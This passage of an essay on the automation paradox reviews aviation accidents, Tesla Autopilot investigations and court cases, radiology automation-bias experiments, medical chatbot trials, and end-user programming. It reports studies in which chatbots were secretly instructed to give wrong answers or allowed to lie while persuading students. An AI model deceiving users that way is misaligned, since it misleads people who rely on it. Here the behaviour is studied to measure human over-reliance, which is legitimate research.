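The experiment separated hand-flying from the mental work that goes with it. To test hand-flying, the researchers compared full automation, steering by hand with the flight director and autothrottle on, and flying with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Only 2 of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with everything off, but they were all together fairly good at it. On arrivals, the pilots strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases, compared with 4 of 48 under full automation,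 and they left the assigned course once.

Pilots had more trouble in the mixed condition, steering by hand with the flight director and autothrottle on, than in either of the others. When they had to break off a landing and climb away, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets in the mixed condition, but only 2 of 32 without the flight director. Similar errors on arrivals led Casner and colleagues to suspect that pilots may not fully understand the autothrottle when the autopilot is off. They raised this before the NTSB published its findings on the Asiana crash, in which the same combination proved fatal.

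The pilots did much worse at the mental work. The researchers took away the flight management computer and asked them to navigate by radio beacons, a method they had all learned but no longer practised. Nearly all could operate the equipment, but they had difficulty keeping track of where they were and what came next. Only one pilot made no significant error. Seven missed or misjudged the point where they should have broken off the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three went below the minimum safe altitude.

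The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally announce them.

| Fault | Noticed something wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
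| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

The last fault resembles the one on Flight 447. Nearly all the pilots diagnosed it, but often too late to avoid a stall warning. At the first warning, 14 of the 16 pilots correctly lowered the nose, but only 5 added thrust. Half of the pilots went on to trigger between 4 and 13 warnings each.

Bainbridge expected physical control skills to fade with disuse, but this evidence suggests they last better than she feared, at least in people who once learned them thoroughly. The evidence does support her worry about diagnosis. A 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues cite found the same difference between the two kinds of skill in pilots who had not flown for four months.

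Mind-wandering may explain some of the difference. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With full automation, their minds were off the flight 20% of the time, compared with about 7% when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues think that pilots who stop following the flight lose the ability to do so. That is plausible, but with 16 people and no earlier measurements, weaker pilots may instead be more prone to daydreaming. The study also can't show how much anyone had forgotten, and a real crew would have had the warnings and a second pilot who was allowed to speak.

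### What the industry did about it

Aviation has mostly responded by making sure the pilots who supervise the automation remain experts. The training file of Flight 447's captain lists simulator sessions, ground courses and several formal checks in the two seasons before the accident. When he moved to the A330 in 2007, examiners found him unfit after a test flight, and he had to do another month of supervised flying before he passed. The older copilot had flown the outward leg to Rio himself because he needed a recent landing to keep his licence for the aircraft type current. In the United States, Casner and colleagues note, pilots who go more than six months without practice may not fly by instruments.

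None of this prevented the two accidents, and both sets of investigators found that the training had covered the wrong things. The BEA recommended regular exercises in recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude. It also criticised simulator drills that pilots know in advance, because such drills can't prepare them for surprise. Casner and colleagues similarly found that pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their airline training did no better on the three faults than those who said they didn't. So training probably helps only if it resembles the failure.

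After the Asiana 214 crash, the NTSB issued 27 recommendations. In a letter to the airline, *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked for more manual flying in training and on ordinary flights. Asiana officials said they were already adding simulator hours for landings without automation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014).

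The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had identified weaknesses in how crews manage automation as early as 1996. Werfelman (2022), in *New Guidance for Flight Path Management*, reported that the FAA still saw vulnerabilities in this area. About nine months later, the agency issued guidance to airlines on the subject, *Flightpath Management* (2022). In it, the FAA asks that every pilot be "fully capable of manually flying the aircraft", and that airlines identify suitable occasions on normal flights for pilots to practise. The guidance is still in force but is not binding, although the underlying training topics are compulsory.

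Investigators also recommended changes to the aircraft. The BEA wanted regulators to consider an angle-of-attack indicator in the cockpit, a dedicated warning when airspeed readings disagree, and a stall alarm that keeps working at low speeds. The NTSB wanted a simpler design for the 777's automatic systems. These proposals address the paradox by reducing what the crew has to know.

Two accidents are little evidence of whether autopilots are a good idea. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide between 2018 and 2022, compared with one for every 350,000 between 1968 and 1977. Better engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and training all helped, so it would be difficult to work out automation's share. But on the day the NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart,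 faulted the Asiana crew for relying too much on automation, he also said that "automation has made aviation safer", as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014). Nobody investigates the flights on which an autopilot prevented an accident, so the published record understates the benefits.

Aviation therefore strongly supports one part of the argument, that expertise remains necessary after automation and can decay or fail to develop even among professionals. It provides no evidence that the least able people are the keenest on the tool, because airlines give autopilots only to people who can already fly.

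### The same job for anyone who buys the car

*Driver assistance* means a system that steers and controls speed while the human driver must keep watching and stay ready to take over. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example. Its cruise control keeps its distance from the car ahead, and its Autosteer feature keeps the car in its lane. The driver's job resembles that of an airline pilot in cruise, except that there is no second driver and a hazard may be seconds away. Buyers need an ordinary driving licence, and nobody tests them on the system.

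Many drivers misjudge what driver-assistance systems can do. In a 2022 survey of about 600 regular users of three such systems, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, found that 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% of those with Tesla's Autopilot and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. None of the three systems makes a car fully self-driving. Their names can't fully explain the results, since "Super Cruise" suggests less automation than "Autopilot" does. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, which may influence them more than the name does.

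The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), was slow to see a problem. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA investigated and closed the case without identifying a pattern of defects, though it said this did not rule out a defect. In July 2023, another Tesla hit the side of a turning lorry in Virginia in a fatal crash.

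By then the regulator was well into a much larger investigation. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), it looked at 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and set aside about half, because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, and 14 people died.
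- In 145, the car lost its grip and left the road, for example in the wet.
- In 111, the driver seems to have switched off Autosteer by accident, and the car left the road.

In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), NHTSA was able to work out how long the hazard would have been visible to someone watching the road in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them, and ten seconds or more in 19 of those 59. In the 135 incidents with braking data, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had satisfied the checks that Tesla used at the time to make sure they were paying attention.

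This is good evidence that people stop watching, but weaker evidence that they lack expertise. Almost any licensed driver can see a fire engine and brake for it, so these drivers lacked attention, and perhaps a correct idea of what the car would do by itself. The accidental switch-offs are closer to the Asiana case, because the car stopped steering but kept controlling its speed, and drivers could easily believe that both functions were still on. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes closely, and 43 happened within five seconds of the steering switching off.

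Design also mattered. NHTSA compared Autopilot with rival systems and called Tesla an outlier for pairing a capable system with weak checks on the driver. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, whereas the rival systems let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA thought this could discourage drivers from staying involved. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control, while competitors use words such as "assist".

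In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, covering every model with Autopilot. It accepted that its controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and changed the software to give clearer and more effective warnings. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether the changes had worked.

A more ambitious Tesla product shows the problem of takeover more clearly because, as over the Atlantic, the person gets the controls when conditions are worst. The product, formerly called Full Self-Driving, is now Full Self-Driving (Supervised), because the driver must still watch the road. According to the Associated Press's *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026), NHTSA stepped up an investigation in March 2026 into nine crashes in which the software didn't quickly alert drivers to take control when fog or other poor conditions impaired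 its cameras. The inquiry could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. Tesla told the regulator that newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes.

### Tesla's reply, and the courts

Tesla says that drivers are responsible for driving and that its technology makes them safer. It publishes figures showing that its cars travel further between crashes with Autopilot on than with it off. If that difference were entirely due to Autopilot, the system would be saving lives despite some misuse, as autopilots do in aircraft.

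The figures don't settle whether Autopilot makes driving safer. People mostly use driver assistance on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway. NHTSA points out that Tesla mostly learns of crashes in which an airbag or similar device went off, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA showed that many of the crashes it counted were avoidable, but it had no reliable crash rate to compare them with, so it can't say whether Autopilot's users crash more or less often than they would have without it.

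In August 2025, a Florida jury held Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash. In April of that year, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot through Key Largo at 62 miles an hour when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*, Tesla had to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

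Tesla argued that McGee was solely to blame and that carmakers aren't liable for the harm reckless drivers cause. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce supported Tesla, warning that the verdict could hold back innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). Angulo and the Benavides family replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In early November, Tesla was still urging the appeals court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

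The jury's split of the blame seems to describe the problem reasonably well, whatever the appeals court decides. McGee surely knew he ought to look at the road. He may also have thought the car would drive safely for a few seconds if he looked away, and the product's name gave him some reason to think so.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles decided in December 2025 that Tesla had misled customers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and threatened a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state. It dropped the threat in February 2026, after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there. A federal judge in California had already called the name "Autopilot" misleading in May 2025, when he allowed a misrepresentation claim to go ahead over the death of a driver whose Model S hit a fire engine at about 70 miles an hour in 2023. According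 to a Chinese news report from September, IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), Tesla settled the case on confidential terms, so no jury will decide whether the name misled him.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Airlines choose their pilots, train them on each type of aircraft, test them repeatedly and ground those who fail. A car buyer takes one driving test, often decades before the system exists. People who use AI to write code or legal documents may have passed no test. In training and testing, Lovable's customers are much closer to car buyers than to pilots. They are also worse off than either because they may not recognise the fault when they open the database settings, whereas a driver who looks up can see the lorry and knows what to do about it.

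In other respects AI users have it easier. Flight 447 was outside its normal limits in less than a minute, and drivers often had under five seconds. Someone with a faulty contract or app can usually take a day over it, or show it to somebody else. That removes much of what makes takeover hard, including the startle that the BEA blamed for part of the copilots' confusion. It also makes sustained vigilance less important, because a document doesn't change while the reader's mind wanders. (AI agents that send emails or run code by themselves are an exception, and are more like the car.)

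The chance to undo a mistake varies more. A lawyer can withdraw a bad citation before the hearing, but nobody can recall leaked data or money that an agent has sent. A sensible user would work more like a pilot before an irreversible step and could be more relaxed the rest of the time.

The largest difference between aircraft or cars and software or contracts is in how errors come to light. A plane crash is obvious, and a public body then spends months or years finding the cause. The whole industry can then change its training, as it slowly did after these two accidents. Car crashes get less attention, but police record many of them, and a regulator was able to collect 956 and look for patterns. An app can leak data without anyone noticing, and a wrong clause in a contract may never matter. When such an error does surface, usually nobody has to report it, so thousands of people can make the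 same mistake separately.

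## Do less expert users miss more of an AI system's errors?

Experiments can measure what share of an AI system's errors each kind of user catches, because the researchers know which of the system's suggestions are wrong. Court records and crash reports can't be used for this because they contain only the errors that got through. Radiology offers some of the most direct comparisons, since people at every stage of training read the same kinds of scan. These experiments test the third premise of the argument, that people without expertise miss errors that experts would catch.

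### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they presented as an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The system's first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers some reason to trust it. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

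| Radiologists | Number | Chose the correct category when the suggestion was right | Chose it when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct suggestions, the three groups were almost equally accurate. With wrong ones, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced. Inexperienced readers were also significantly more likely than either other group to follow a suggestion that was too alarming. The less expert readers therefore did miss more of the system's errors, but the experts also did badly, which Dratsch called surprising. When the suggestion was wrong, they chose the wrong category more than half the time, even though they had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair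 Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher.

In the illustrative example earlier, the novice caught one error in ten and the expert caught eight. The real figures were closer to two and four and a half. The readers also departed from roughly a fifth of the correct suggestions, which the example had mostly ignored. Someone who accepted every suggestion on the last 40 mammograms would have been right on 28 of them, or 70%. If the percentages in the table apply to those 40, the very experienced readers scored about 71% and the inexperienced about 62%. So the experts' checking gained almost nothing over blind acceptance, and the novices would have done better not to check. (Choosing a neighbouring category counted as an error, and some of those choices may have been defensible.)

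There were only five very experienced readers, so their 45.5% comes from about 60 readings. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, reported a more serious limitation: the radiologists didn't read any mammograms without the system. Some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may simply have been harder to read.

A newer experiment found a much wider gap between beginners and people only a few years ahead of them. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each case was a written report of the findings that included an AI estimate of the cancer risk. The estimate was sensible in one version of the case and badly wrong in another, and each trainee saw only one version of each case.

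Early-stage trainees recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the AI's risk estimate was sensible and 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced trainees did about as well in both cases, at 90.7% and 89.3%. Most worryingly, when the AI wrongly gave a cancer a lower risk, early-stage trainees managed it correctly 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the estimate was sensible. Advanced trainees also trusted the wrong estimates less, rating their confidence in them at a median of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for early-stage trainees.

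The trainees resisted bad advice when specialists with 15 years' experience didn't, most likely because the errors the trainees saw were easier to spot. The wrong estimates differed from the sensible ones by at least 33 percentage points, and the report beside them set out the evidence in words. Dratsch's readers had to find the evidence in an image and then choose an exact category. If this explanation is right, expertise helps most with errors that contradict something the expert can plainly see, and much less with subtle ones. But the trainee study had only ten people in each group and no real patients, so the advanced group's near-perfect resistance may not carry over to a hospital.

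### Better detection and more false alarms

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, made the comparison that Dratsch's study lacked. Nine radiologists checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst and cause a dangerous bleed. They read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI product and once without it. Three were trainees with a year or less in neuroradiology, three were qualified radiologists and three were qualified neuroradiologists.

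*Sensitivity* is the share of real aneurysms that a reader finds. The scans contained 12 aneurysms, so each group of three readers had 36 chances to find one. The inexperienced readers' sensitivity rose from 0.69 without AI, or about 25 of the 36, to 1.00 with it. The very experienced readers, who had little room to improve, went from 0.94 to 0.97.

The product had also marked something harmless as an aneurysm in half of the scans. Kim and colleagues compared readers' ratings of these false alarms with and without the AI's mark, on a scale from 1 ("certainly not present") to 4 ("certainly present"). Inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating 63.3% of the time when they worked alone and 23.3% when they saw the mark. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0% to 46.7%, a change that chance could explain, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%.

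These percentages measure lost certainty, so they include readers who moved from "certainly not" to "likely not" but still thought there was no aneurysm. A stricter measure is *specificity*, roughly the share of patients without an aneurysm whom the reader correctly clears. The inexperienced group's specificity fell from 0.81 to 0.66, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. These readers did become more cautious, recommending a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the 30 false alarms instead of 9.

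On this evidence, the novices were worse at dismissing the system's mistakes but still had much to gain from using it. They found every aneurysm, and a missed one can kill. An unnecessary MRI costs money and causes worry, but it can also lead to riskier tests. Whether the benefit outweighs these harms depends on how often the product raises false alarms in ordinary use. Only about 2% of people have an aneurysm, so even an accurate system will produce more false alarms than correct ones.

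The samples are tiny. Each false-alarm percentage comes from 30 ratings by three people, so one unusually trusting trainee could have changed the result a lot. Kim and colleagues also chose the scans based on what the software had marked, rightly or wrongly, so their results provide little evidence about aneurysms it fails to mark. Many of the readers assumed that the manufacturer had designed the software to miss very little, and they weren't much concerned about missed aneurysms.

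They may have been too relaxed. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a later experiment in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. An unmarked image can influence a reader as strongly as a wrong mark, and the reader has no mark to question.

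Fear of blame can also make people act on AI output they doubt, and more skill wouldn't change that. Two of Kim's readers said they would feel obliged to follow up whatever the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because of the possible legal consequences.

### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

All of these readers had medical degrees, but the people in the newer version of the paradox have no relevant training. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how such people fare when using a large language model in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors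 had agreed the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group relied on an internet search or what they already knew.

When the models were given the full scenario without a human user, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people using the models. All the groups did about equally badly at choosing what to do. They were right 43% of the time overall, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

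Bean and colleagues traced where the models' knowledge failed to reach users. The first problem was that a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and only 7 of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would have known which missing details mattered and asked for them, but patients often don't know what matters, so describing the problem takes expertise.

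The models also caused part of this loss. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss was larger. In about half of the conversations where the model mentioned a relevant condition, the user left it out of their final answer. The models mentioned 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed 1.3, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better at picking out the right suggestions than someone choosing from the model's list at random.

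Many of these users saw a correct suggestion and discarded it, so this isn't simple automation bias, which leads people to accept too much. Both failures involve an inability to tell good suggestions from bad ones, as the paradox predicts.

The trial had no expert users, so it can't show that a doctor would have got more out of the same chatbots. But one result suggests that it was possible to get more out of them than the participants did. When the researchers replaced the participants with another language model playing the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases.

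Participants used the three models between August and October 2024, and current models are far more capable. A model that asks about missing symptoms could prevent much of the first loss, and one that gives a short, ranked answer might reduce the second. Bean and colleagues thought newer models would score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether real users would benefit. Their results justify that doubt, since neither performance on exam-style questions nor performance with simulated patients predicted how well people did. Still, the 34.5% figure is a poor guide to how well someone would do with a chatbot today.

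### Doctors waste good advice too

Doctors have had similar trouble making use of a model's correct answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of doctors using AI, found one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Bean and colleagues cite a similar result for chest X-rays: radiologists did no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone.

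These results are evidence against the simple view that experts check well and novices check badly. The doctors could describe a case properly and judge the answer, yet they still missed most of the benefit. Some may have trusted their own first impression too much. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues point out that senior clinicians sometimes dismiss a correct alert because it conflicts with a view they have already formed. Someone with no view can't make that mistake, so expertise could occasionally make a person worse at using a very good tool.

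Doctors can also miss an AI system's errors even when they know it can be wrong. Sánchez describes a trial in which a language model's wrong advice misled doctors trained in AI literacy. So although a warning that AI can be wrong might have prevented many of the invented court citations, it may help much less when checking the output requires difficult judgement.

Sánchez rates the evidence that reliance on AI harms doctors' performance as weak, because it comes from single studies or ones with design problems. The evidence for benefit is stronger in narrower tasks, such as breast screening and colonoscopy, where software marks something for a doctor to look at. In large trials of both, AI increased the number of cancers or growths doctors found.

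### Losing the willingness to say "I don't know"

People who did poorly on McIntosh and colleagues' puzzles at least felt less sure of their answers, but a fluent answer from an AI system could remove that useful doubt.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animated film, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so that relying on it could not be a sensible way to save effort. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining.

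The table shows the share of questions that participants declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI, no payment | AI, no payment | No AI, payment | AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice appeared automatically) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Access to the AI made people much more confident and much less accurate. In experiment 2, without payment, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%. People were assigned to groups at random, so both groups should have known about the same amount about films. Some people with the AI must therefore have got questions wrong that they would have got right without it, which is automation bias in the strict sense.

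Payment helped a little. In experiment 2, it reduced how often people consulted the AI from 5.4 of the six questions to 4.9, and raised their share of right answers from 10% to 17%. In experiments 3 and 4, people with the AI declined to answer more often when they had money at stake, but still far less often than people without it. Based on the averages from experiment 2, people lost about 38 cents over the six questions with the AI and about 8 cents without it. A 38-cent loss is substantial relative to the basic fee of 30 pence, but it isn't a strong incentive to think carefully.

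The experiments don't compare experts with novices, and they probably exaggerate the problem in everyday use. Most people find that AI answers factual questions well, and the participants had no way to know that the researchers had picked questions it tends to get wrong. Newer models frequently got all but the hardest of the six questions right. When a tool is usually correct, it is sensible to answer more questions with its help. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people's willingness to decline a question would drop as much if the advice were mostly good.

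The results undermine the hope that novices' modesty will protect them from an AI system's errors. People without AI were appropriately unsure, with an average confidence of 30 when they were right 28% of the time. One fluent but wrong answer from the AI removed most of that doubt.

### Errors that anyone could have checked

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5.

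Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to about half the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 46% of the questions right. People with it got 71% right when it was correct and 32% right when it was wrong. They chose to consult it on just over half the questions, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 80% of the time.

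The 80% figure overstates how gullible participants were. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that tempt most people, so many participants would have given them without its help. Averaged over both kinds of question, people with the chatbot scored about 51%, a little better than people without it. The chatbot was wrong half the time but seems to have done no harm overall, because people were wrong slightly more often than that without it.

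Missing this error is harder to excuse because the check is so easy. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, not the $1.10 given in the problem. Almost any adult can do that sum, so these people probably had the skill to find the error, but they didn't look for it. Failing to check is a different problem from the lack of expertise in the automation paradox, and it is easier to fix.

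In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to get participants to reject more of the chatbot's wrong advice. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned straight after each question whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for everyone else. They were also quicker to accept good advice, so they hadn't merely become more suspicious. But wrong advice still lowered their scores, to 46% from the 64% they got on questions without the chatbot. The same participants received both the payment and the feedback, so it's impossible to say which of them helped.

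Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of who followed bad advice. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were better at resisting it, but in the second, scores didn't predict whether people followed the chatbot. General intelligence isn't the same as expertise, and the seven questions were puzzles rather than professional work. Still, the mixed result is a reason to doubt that intelligence protects people much from bad advice.

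### Learning that a tool is unreliable

A user who can't catch individual errors might still notice over time that a tool is bad. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people learn this only if somebody tells them the right answers.

In the first two of the four experiments, students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer with some students and was always right with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student's original answer.

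Students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the chatbot persuaded 95% of them if its four previous answers had all been right, and 61% if they had all been wrong. Students in the second experiment never saw the correct answers, and the figures were 90% and 89%, so the chatbot's earlier errors made almost no difference to how persuasive it was.

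The students felt least sure about these questions, so they had little reason to resist. In the third experiment, the chatbot had the harder task of talking people out of a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of. It succeeded with 21% of people after four wrong answers with feedback, and with 48% without feedback. A bare statement of the wrong answer was much less persuasive than a conversation, which suggests that the chatbot's arguments accounted for much of the effect.

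The researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. An ordinary assistant's mistakes are unintentional, and it may change its answer when a user objects. The experiments are therefore closer to a worst case than to normal use, although a typical user is also never told that the tool is wrong.

Jones and colleagues also found some evidence that knowledge helps. In the first two experiments, each student's first conversation was about a question they felt sure of. In those conversations, the chatbot changed 84% of students' minds when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On the questions students felt least sure of, it was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth. This compares subjects that the same group of people felt they knew well and badly, so other differences between experts and novices are less likely to explain the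 result. But the researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and when they looked at first conversations again in the third experiment, the difference was too small to detect. Feeling sure is also a rough measure of knowledge, since half of the confident answers the researchers selected were wrong.

Novices can notice some problems. Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, studied journals in which 145 first-year software students recorded their use of AI. The students reported changing or rejecting its output, or asking it for something better, 172 times. In 74% of these cases the output didn't suit the task, for instance because it was too generic, and in only 17% it was incorrect. Perhaps the AI made few factual errors, or perhaps the students could see when something wasn't what they wanted but not when it was false. We can't tell which from the journals, because nobody counted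 the errors the students missed.

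## What happens when people who cannot program build software?

People who can't read code can still see whether a program does what they wanted. Software companies have relied on that ability for about fifty years to sell tools to non-programmers, and the tools have usually worked. But each kind of tool also left its users to make some decision whose consequences they couldn't see on the screen.

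### Programming without programmers

In 1974, Donald Chamberlin and Raymond Boyce of IBM described a language for querying databases, intended for people who weren't computer specialists, such as accountants and urban planners. It grew into SQL, which programmers use every day but most accountants never learn. The access rules that protect an app built with Lovable are written in SQL.

James Martin, a consultant who had worked at IBM, proposed in *Application Development Without Programmers* (1982) that office staff use query languages and report generators to produce their own reports and simple applications. His reason was that companies wanted far more software than their programmers could write. He still expected specialists to design the shared databases and run "information centres" where users could get help. The tools removed much of the coding, but somebody still had to decide what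 data to keep and what each item meant.

Spreadsheets spread much further. They reached personal computers with VisiCalc in 1979, and they let accountants write small programs, in the form of formulas, without thinking of it as programming. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii spent years collecting studies of spreadsheet errors. When auditors carefully checked spreadsheets in real use, they found errors in roughly nine out of ten. In experiments, people got a few per cent of their formulas wrong. Even a low error rate makes a mistake likely in a large sheet. If each formula independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, a sheet with 100 formulas has an 87% chance of containing at least one error.

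Programmers make mistakes at rates similar to those of spreadsheet users, so Panko didn't think the users were unusually careless. But programmers expect mistakes and spend much of a project testing and inspecting their code, which spreadsheet users rarely do. Experience with spreadsheets helped little. In a 1987 experiment at IBM, nine experienced users built three spreadsheets each, felt confident about them, and made errors in 44% of them. Knowing the subject isn't enough either. In a famous 2010 paper on government debt, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff left five countries out of an average because a formula covered too few rows. The result looked plausible, and the mistake became public three years later, after a graduate student obtained the file.

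Low-code tools, which became popular in the 2010s, let people assemble an app from ready-made forms and tables. The maker still has to decide who may see which table. In August 2021, the security company UpGuard reported that 47 organisations had exposed 38 million records through apps made with Microsoft's low-code tool, Power Apps. The tool left the relevant permissions off unless the maker switched them on. Large companies, including Microsoft, had made this mistake. Microsoft then turned the permissions on by default for new sites, which protected later makers even if they didn't understand the problem.

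Automated machine learning similarly promised to let people build predictive models without expertise. The user uploads a table of past cases and picks the column to predict, and the software tries many kinds of model and keeps the most accurate. It can't determine whether the table suits the purpose. Suppose a gym wants to predict which members will leave, and one column records whether the member has returned their locker key. Nearly everyone who left has returned it, so the model is very accurate on past members. But it is useless for current members, who all still have their keys. Data scientists learn to look for this error, called leakage, but a newcomer could reasonably take a score of 99% as a success.

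### Who checks the code?

Vibe coding replaced the formulas and menus with ordinary language. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025 (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026, *Vibe Coding*). A month later, the programmer Simon Willison argued that someone who has reviewed, tested and understood everything the AI wrote is using it as a typing assistant, not vibe coding.

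By that standard, some people in the most relevant survey of vibe coders probably don't qualify. For *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe surveyed 162 people in early 2026, with 54 in each of three groups: people with no programming training or professional experience, novices who had done some coursework or small projects, and professionals.

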